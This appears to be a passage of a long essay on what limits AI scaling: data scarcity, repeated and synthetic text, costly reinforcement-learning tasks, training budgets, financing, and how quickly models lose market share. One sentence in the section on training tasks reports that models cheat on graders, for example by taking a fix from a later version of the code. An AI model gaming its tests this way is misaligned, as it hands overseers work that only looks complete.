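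The total also hides shortages of particular kinds of text. *Arkios* (2026), on an English–Nepali model, reports finding only 4.18 billion tokens of usable public Nepali. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) puts Chinese at just 1.3% of web content. Some sources are also producing less new text as people turn to AI. 爱范儿 reports that monthly questions on the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

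In a December 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data the fossil fuel of AI. People built up the internet's text over decades, there is only one internet, and laboratories are using it far faster than it grows. The comparison is good on those points, but text, unlike coal, can be used more than once.

### What a second reading is worth

A 2023 formula by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain and criticize, converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

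D̂ = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and R\* sets how slowly repetition loses its value. If R\* is 15, for example, three extra passes are worth about 2.7U fresh tokens, and no amount of repetition can make the text worth more than 16U fresh tokens.

Lovelace and colleagues found that this formula is too optimistic, because repetition can eventually make a model worse. The model memorizes details of its training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere, and larger models do this more readily. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters. They tested the formulas by training models with the settings each one gave. With 500 million unique tokens and their largest compute budget, the older formula gave 950 million parameters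 and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model predicted new text better.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have reduced the loss by the same amount. A token in a second pass was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes when it used 300. The models had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

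Repeating text to get the equivalent of five times as much data would support 25 times as much compute, or two years of growth at the recent rate. The 400-trillion estimate already includes this gain, so repetition would postpone the forecast date only if laboratories got more from it than Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

Laboratories might be able to make up for scarce text with extra compute, which would help because compute keeps getting cheaper. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated training on the same text with stronger safeguards against memorization and several models working together, and needed 5.17 times less data than its baseline. *q0* (2026) reports a roughly 13-fold gain with as many as 256 passes in total. Both results come from very small experiments and may not hold at larger scale.

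### Images, video and private messages

Adding every image and video in the estimate to the indexed text would multiply the stock by about 4.2. Because data needs grow with the square root of compute, that would support about 18 times as much compute, which is less than two years of growth. A model can still learn things from images that text describes poorly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on text and images together so that each improves performance on the other.

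Social media and private messages might delay the shortage by another year and a half, according to Villalobos and colleagues. But using them would seriously violate people's privacy, the text is probably lower in quality, and rival companies control different parts of it. Scientific databases hold far more data, but nobody knows how much a language model would learn from data such as trillions of letters of DNA.

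### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity, and developers already train on it on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a family of open models, four of which trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of these were synthetic, or generated by models, including mathematics solutions, programming exercises and rewritten web pages. The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and ranked first or second on most agent and coding tests against four open-weight models from around the same time, but it was weaker at expert-level science. The developers did not train a matching model on human text alone, so these results show that synthetic data can be a large part of a good model's training but not that it is as useful as human writing.

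Synthetic data can also damage models. As The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) recounts, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose rare material and become more uniform. Suppose, for example, that 0.1% of a model's texts contain a certain idiom, and a new model trains on 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 contains the idiom. If none does, the new model cannot learn it, and neither can any later model trained only on its output.

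Training on model-generated text is most likely to do damage when each generation of models trains mainly on the unfiltered output of the last. Villalobos and colleagues cite research in which greater variety, or mixing in human text, reduced the damage. Developers can also base the new text on human writing. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot reworded factual material and rewrote mathematics in the style of study notes. This gives a model several ways to learn the same fact but adds few new facts.

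Uncontrolled synthetic text is harder to avoid. *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026) reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. DeepSeek removes mass-produced pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. Text written before 2023 is likely to become more valuable because laboratories can be fairly sure that people wrote it.

### Answers a computer can check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and a computer can test code by running it.

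Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own attempts, with a program scoring each one. The scores provide information that did not come from human text, and the successful attempts can become training examples for other models. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system from 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games.

In 2025 it was unclear how far reinforcement learning could improve language models. *Slowdown After 2028* cited a study that compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better when each model had only a few attempts at a problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The essay took this as a sign that the training might mostly bring out abilities the original model already had.

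Mathematical results from 2026 make that view much harder to defend. In July, according to AFP, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same month, OpenAI established how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that the proof was checked in Lean.

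No model could have copied these proofs from its training text. The results show that a limited stock of human text need not limit ability in a field where computers can check the work. They do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since models first learn mathematics from human writing and can reason for a long time before they answer.

### What good tasks cost

Someone still has to provide problems for the models to attempt. Outside mathematics, this often means building an environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, and a grader that decides whether the model has done the task. Barber and Denain collected prices from 18 people at AI laboratories and the companies that supply them:

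| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200–$2,000 |
| Unusually complex programming task | up to $20,000 |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The price of a task is still comparable to the cost of the compute a laboratory spends on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, and that the laboratory uses the task in five training runs:

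64 × 0.5 × $15 × 5 = $2,400

They conclude that it makes little sense to save money on tasks and then waste compute on bad ones. Their company, Mechanize, builds training tasks, so it benefits if laboratories agree. They also estimate compute costs from the retail price of tokens, which probably overstates what a laboratory pays. Still, 100,000 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $200 million, which the leading laboratories can afford.

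High-quality training data is harder to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Models also cheat, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code they are supposed to fix, so builders have to revise a grader many times.

Good tasks also become less useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reached about 70%. Laboratories therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks, which fewer people can write.

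Running the environments is a smaller obstacle. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where a model can act safely, to train and test Kimi K3. Moonshot could restore a saved sandbox in 49 milliseconds.

### Feedback that takes months

Feedback comes far more slowly from long projects. If an agent needs a month to finish a task, 64 attempts use more than five years of agent time, and the laboratory waits a month before it can adjust anything based on the results. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether training AI for month-long work would require month-long environments, at astronomical cost. Agents usually work faster than people, so a month of office work might take them only days. Developers can also split a project into shorter tasks, but scores on those tasks may not show whether an early decision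 will cause trouble months later.

Other work is difficult to judge even when finished. For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek-V4 scores its own attempts against written criteria, and training improves its judging along with its other abilities. This method needs little human labeling, but if the model scores confident prose above sound reasoning, training will reinforce confident prose. METR found in November that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that such judges are still unreliable where human feedback is hardest to replace.

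Physical experiments have delays that faster computers cannot remove. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from the real world to surpass what people know about it. If a model designs a battery that should survive 1,000 charging cycles of three hours each, testing it takes about four months. A simulation would be much quicker but could miss a chemical reaction that nobody has measured. A laboratory with more test equipment could try more designs at once but would still wait four months for each result.

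## Capital and how long spending can grow

A laboratory can keep buying harder tasks, more test equipment and more electricity only as long as someone will pay for them. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about threefold a year, while the American economy grows about 4–5% a year including inflation, so growth in AI spending will eventually have to slow. How much this slows progress depends on how much of the growth in compute has come from higher spending rather than better chips.

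### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI breaks the growth of training compute since 2018 into three trends. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, laboratories used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for about a third of the growth, using more chips for two fifths, and faster chips for the rest.

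Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in chip performance per dollar. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Their product, 5.2, is close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute. Longer runs count as higher spending here because they use up more of each chip's working life. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found slower cost growth, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), so threefold is a reasonable round figure for yearly growth in spending.

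Runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. A laboratory that starts later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run may finish behind a shorter one that started after it. Suppose a run of T years has to finish on a fixed date, and waiting a year to start makes each month of training g times as productive. The useful work done is proportional to

T × g^(−T)

A training run that must finish by a set date gets the most effective compute if it lasts T = 1/ln g years, where g is the combined yearly growth factor for chips, methods and budgets. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and methods threefold, with budgets flat, g is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months. If budgets also triple every year, the best length is less than five months. Laboratories can run longer than this if they add chips or change methods partway through. Epoch AI still expects that compute growth could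 slow after 2027 as runs stop getting longer, unless laboratories make up the difference with more chips.

### When a training run would cost one percent of US output

If spending triples every year and chips improve 1.4-fold, compute grows 4.2-fold a year. If spending grows only as fast as the economy, compute growth falls to about 1.5-fold. A hundredfold increase in compute would then take about 12 years instead of a little over three.

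The time before a training run costs 1% of US output is

t = ln(0.01Y/c) / ln(g/1.045)

Y is US output (about $32 trillion a year), c is the cost of a run today, and g is now the yearly growth in that cost. The 1.045 allows for 4.5% growth in output. Laboratories rarely publish what their runs cost, so the table uses three starting values for c.

| Yearly growth in cost | Run costs $300 million today | $1 billion today | $3 billion today |
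|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 8.4 years | 6.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 3× | 6.6 years | 5.5 years | 4.4 years |
| 3.5× | 5.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.9 years |

If a training run costs $1 billion today and that cost triples each year, it would reach 1% of output around the middle of 2032. If the estimate of today's cost is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by only about two years. For comparison, NASA's entire budget peaked at about 0.7% of output during the Apollo program.

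A laboratory's total compute bill would reach 1% of US output much sooner, because it also covers experiments and serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and this spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach 1% of US output in early 2028.

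The two leading laboratories can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Once they use most of it, fourfold growth in their compute would require industry-wide investment to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would then have to reach $7 trillion in 2029, about a fifth of US output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

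### How chipmakers paid for their factories

Chipmakers also faced exponentially rising costs. Under Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubled about every four years, and Kyu reports that a factory cost $14 billion in 2015. Working backward at that rate gives about $180 million in 1990 and $1 billion in 2000. By these figures, one new factory cost about 0.4% of the world's yearly chip sales in 1990, 0.5% in 2000 and 4% in 2015.

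In the 1990s, chip sales grew about 15% a year, almost as fast as factory costs, which grew 19%. After 2000, sales grew much more slowly. The industry could keep building leading-edge factories because far fewer companies were still building them. Rising revenue explains how chipmakers paid for the first decades of Moore's law, but later progress also depended on sales being concentrated in a few companies.

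AI laboratories' costs are growing much faster, so their revenue must too, and so far it has. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for that year was $4.5 billion of revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, according to a report by The Information that Epoch AI cites. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $17 billion, well above its compute bill for the quarter.

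OpenAI's position is weaker. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue had almost tripled in a year to $10 billion, roughly matching the growth of its compute spending, but that the company still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was then about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months. When a company's costs exceed its revenue and both grow at the same rate, its loss grows at that rate too.

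### What the investment has to earn

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, provide most of the buildings and chips. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year and had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, which implies that spending will stay about the same in the fourth quarter. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so the pause in growth does not necessarily reflect weaker demand.

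Third-quarter spending, including Oracle's, was $230 billion, according to Dubach. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion. The comparison is partly unfair because chips and buildings last for years, and the cloud companies also use them for advertising, recommending videos and serving other customers.

A better test compares revenue with depreciation, the part of an asset's cost that its owner charges against each year's income. Suppose the industry invests $1 trillion a year, with two thirds going to hardware that lasts five years and the rest to sites that last 15. After five years, depreciation would be about $780 billion a year. The two laboratories' combined revenue, currently about $108 billion a year, would have to grow 48% a year to match that by then.

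That is far slower than their recent growth, but within the 43–60% a year implied by Anthropic's sales in August and September. The calculation leaves out electricity, staff and interest, which would raise the requirement, and all other AI revenue, which would lower it. It suggests the industry could afford to keep investing $1 trillion a year if revenue growth held near its August and September pace. Doubling or tripling investment again would require another surge in sales.

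### Borrowing and selling shares

Cloud companies once paid for their data centers out of the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI estimated that capital expenditure at the five largest was growing 70% a year and cash from operations 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. If those rates held, cash from operations would cover only about half of capital expenditure two years later. The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its life, but the companies still have to pay for the chip when they buy it.

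They have turned to investors for the difference. By June 10, 2026, the five had raised $255 billion that year from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, alone raised $85 billion by selling shares.

Laboratories can also get compute without paying for the hardware upfront. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of it. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. Only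 some of that difference reflects Broadcom's guarantee, because investors in the unprotected portion are also repaid last.

Higher interest rates alone would not stop construction. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip. An interest rate 2.75 percentage points higher on that sum would add about $1 billion a year, which is roughly what the site costs to operate but much less than the yearly cost of its servers. Phillips expects borrowing costs to rise, but construction would suffer far more if lenders refused to lend than if they charged somewhat higher rates.

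Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance probably won't be the immediate limit on compute. Its case is strong because investors had arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in early 2026. But supplier guarantees protect lenders best when only one laboratory is in trouble. If AI sales fell across the industry, Broadcom would lose orders just as it had to cover a customer's debt. In the late 1990s, telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent lent heavily to their customers and took large losses when many of them failed.

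Shareholders were still willing to invest when Anthropic went public on November 19. The Associated Press reported that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest offering on record. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week but rose to about 45% above it by December 4. The money raised would pay Anthropic's compute bill for two years at the third-quarter rate, but for just under a year if the bill kept growing fourfold a year. Sustaining that growth would therefore require either much higher revenue or repeated fundraising on a similar scale.

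### Whether larger training runs pay

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) ask how quickly a profit-seeking company should increase its spending on training. They assume that each customer buys only if an LLM is good enough for that customer's work. A better LLM attracts more customers and can sell for a higher price, but a larger one costs more to train and run.

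How long spending can grow depends on how much more buyers will pay for better models. If that price rises with the logarithm of quality, Hao and Merrill's model limits growth in profitable training spending to about 4.1-fold a year. They conclude that current growth, which they put at fivefold a year, is too fast, but that figure measures compute and the limit applies to dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, which is below the limit. The spending may still be unprofitable, because the limit is only an upper bound.

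In the model, if chips no longer got cheaper, the limit would fall to threefold, slightly below the current growth in costs. If laboratories ran out of data, the most profitable response to cheaper chips would be to spend less on training, because more compute would not help without more text. The model leaves out competition, though, which can destroy the value of a trained AI model very quickly.

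### How quickly a model loses market share

In a December 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues used weekly sales on OpenRouter to measure how quickly model versions lose revenue share. A version is a trained model whose parameters do not change after release. They began measuring four weeks after each version first appeared, to exclude the time customers needed to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within the next 12 weeks and 96% within a year.

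A model does not wear out, but customers leave it for better ones. Newer models from rival companies accounted for about four fifths of the lost market share, while price cuts on older models accounted for almost none. The developer's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how easily customers switch between models from the same company.

A model can lose market share without losing revenue. If its share falls from 10% to 1% while the market grows from $1 million to $10 million a week, its revenue stays at $100,000 a week. Something similar happened on OpenRouter, where total revenue grew about 12-fold during a typical frontier version's first year. Excluding versions that developers had withdrawn by then, the median version earned only 8% less after a year than it had soon after launch. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than that of the largest developers.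 If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%.

OpenRouter's data probably overstates how readily the average business switches models. Its customers are mostly software developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. The data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, which may have to test a new model for months. Half of the traffic that OpenRouter could classify was programming, where a frontier version lost half its share in nine weeks. The same loss took 29 weeks in role-play, and there was no measurable decline in translation. But consumer apps may switch even faster than OpenRouter's customers, because their owners often change the default model on the day a new one comes out.

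### Why chips last longer than models

When a model becomes obsolete, its owner can run a new one on the same chips. Large cloud companies therefore spread the cost of servers over five or six years, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that model versions lose value about ten times as fast.

Chips still become obsolete as better ones appear. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, a buyer three years from now will pay about 30% as much for the same computing power. After those three years, a company that writes off a chip evenly over six years would still value it at 50% of its original price. An older chip also uses more electricity for the same work, which lowers its value further.

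These accounts may therefore overstate what the chips would be worth in a normal market. Shortages have kept them valuable so far, and rents for AI chips rose in 2026 even though better ones arrived. If supply caught up with demand, rents on old chips could fall quickly. Cloud companies would then have to recognize losses even if customers were using every chip.

### Competition and the cost of development

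Fast obsolescence can drive progress because companies that stop improving lose market share. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals continued would lose about 87% of its share in a year. Even if all the closed developers stopped, each would lose about 41% a year to open-weight models and other alternatives. Similar pressure kept chipmakers to their two-year cycles.

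The same pressure can leave too little time to recover the cost of development. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, if a laboratory keeps 60% of revenue after the cost of serving customers, a new version usually has to reach annual revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch. A $1 billion training run would need to bring in roughly $3 billion a year, or $4.2 billion if the market stopped growing. This would have been hard in mid-2025, when OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $10 billion. It is much easier for a company with Anthropic's current sales, although failed experiments and research for future models add to the cost.

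A version of an AI model is more like a single chip design than a chip factory. Chipmakers can use an aging factory for years to make cheaper products. Much of what an AI laboratory pays for also outlasts any one version, because its data, methods and software help build the next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in ability shrinks by 39–50% a year, far more slowly than a version loses its market share. Laboratories do not report how much they spend on each kind of asset, so outsiders can't tell how much of the investment has lasting value.

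For the two closed developers whose 2025 finances they could examine, Zhang and colleagues found that revenue, minus the cost of serving customers, did not cover the value that earlier development had lost. For OpenAI, this holds only if the cost of serving free users is counted. Sales in 2026 have greatly improved Anthropic's position. Investment can therefore continue despite fast obsolescence while the market grows quickly. If the market grows slowly, fewer laboratories would most likely remain at the frontier, as happened with chip factories, and those that remained would face less pressure to keep up the pace.

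### If investment fell sharply

The world's total AI compute would keep growing even if spending on chips fell by half. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, triple the total a year earlier. The table is based on three assumptions: 2026 adds 2.5 times as much compute as 2025 did, performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, and nobody retires old chips.

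| Spending on AI chips after 2026 | Growth in total compute in 2027 | In 2028 | In 2029 | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises enough to add 2.5× as much each year | 2.6× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 16× |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.6× | 5.4× |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 1.5× | 1.5× | 1.5× | 3.2× |
| Falls by 80%, then stays flat | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.9× |

A fall in spending would also slow the improvement of methods, because some methods help more at larger scale and researchers need compute to test new ones. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year and the yearly gain from methods fell from threefold to twofold, the combined gain would drop from 15-fold to threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for scaling laws, progress would be about 40% of its current pace. If only compute growth slowed, it would be about 56%.

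If funding fell, laboratories would have to postpone their largest training runs. Some might move chips from research to serving paying customers, which would raise revenue immediately but delay the next model. Customers could benefit from lower chip rents, as internet companies did from cheap fiber-optic capacity after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s. Open-weight models would remain available to anyone who could rent the chips to run them, so existing abilities could keep getting cheaper even while few companies could afford to train better models.
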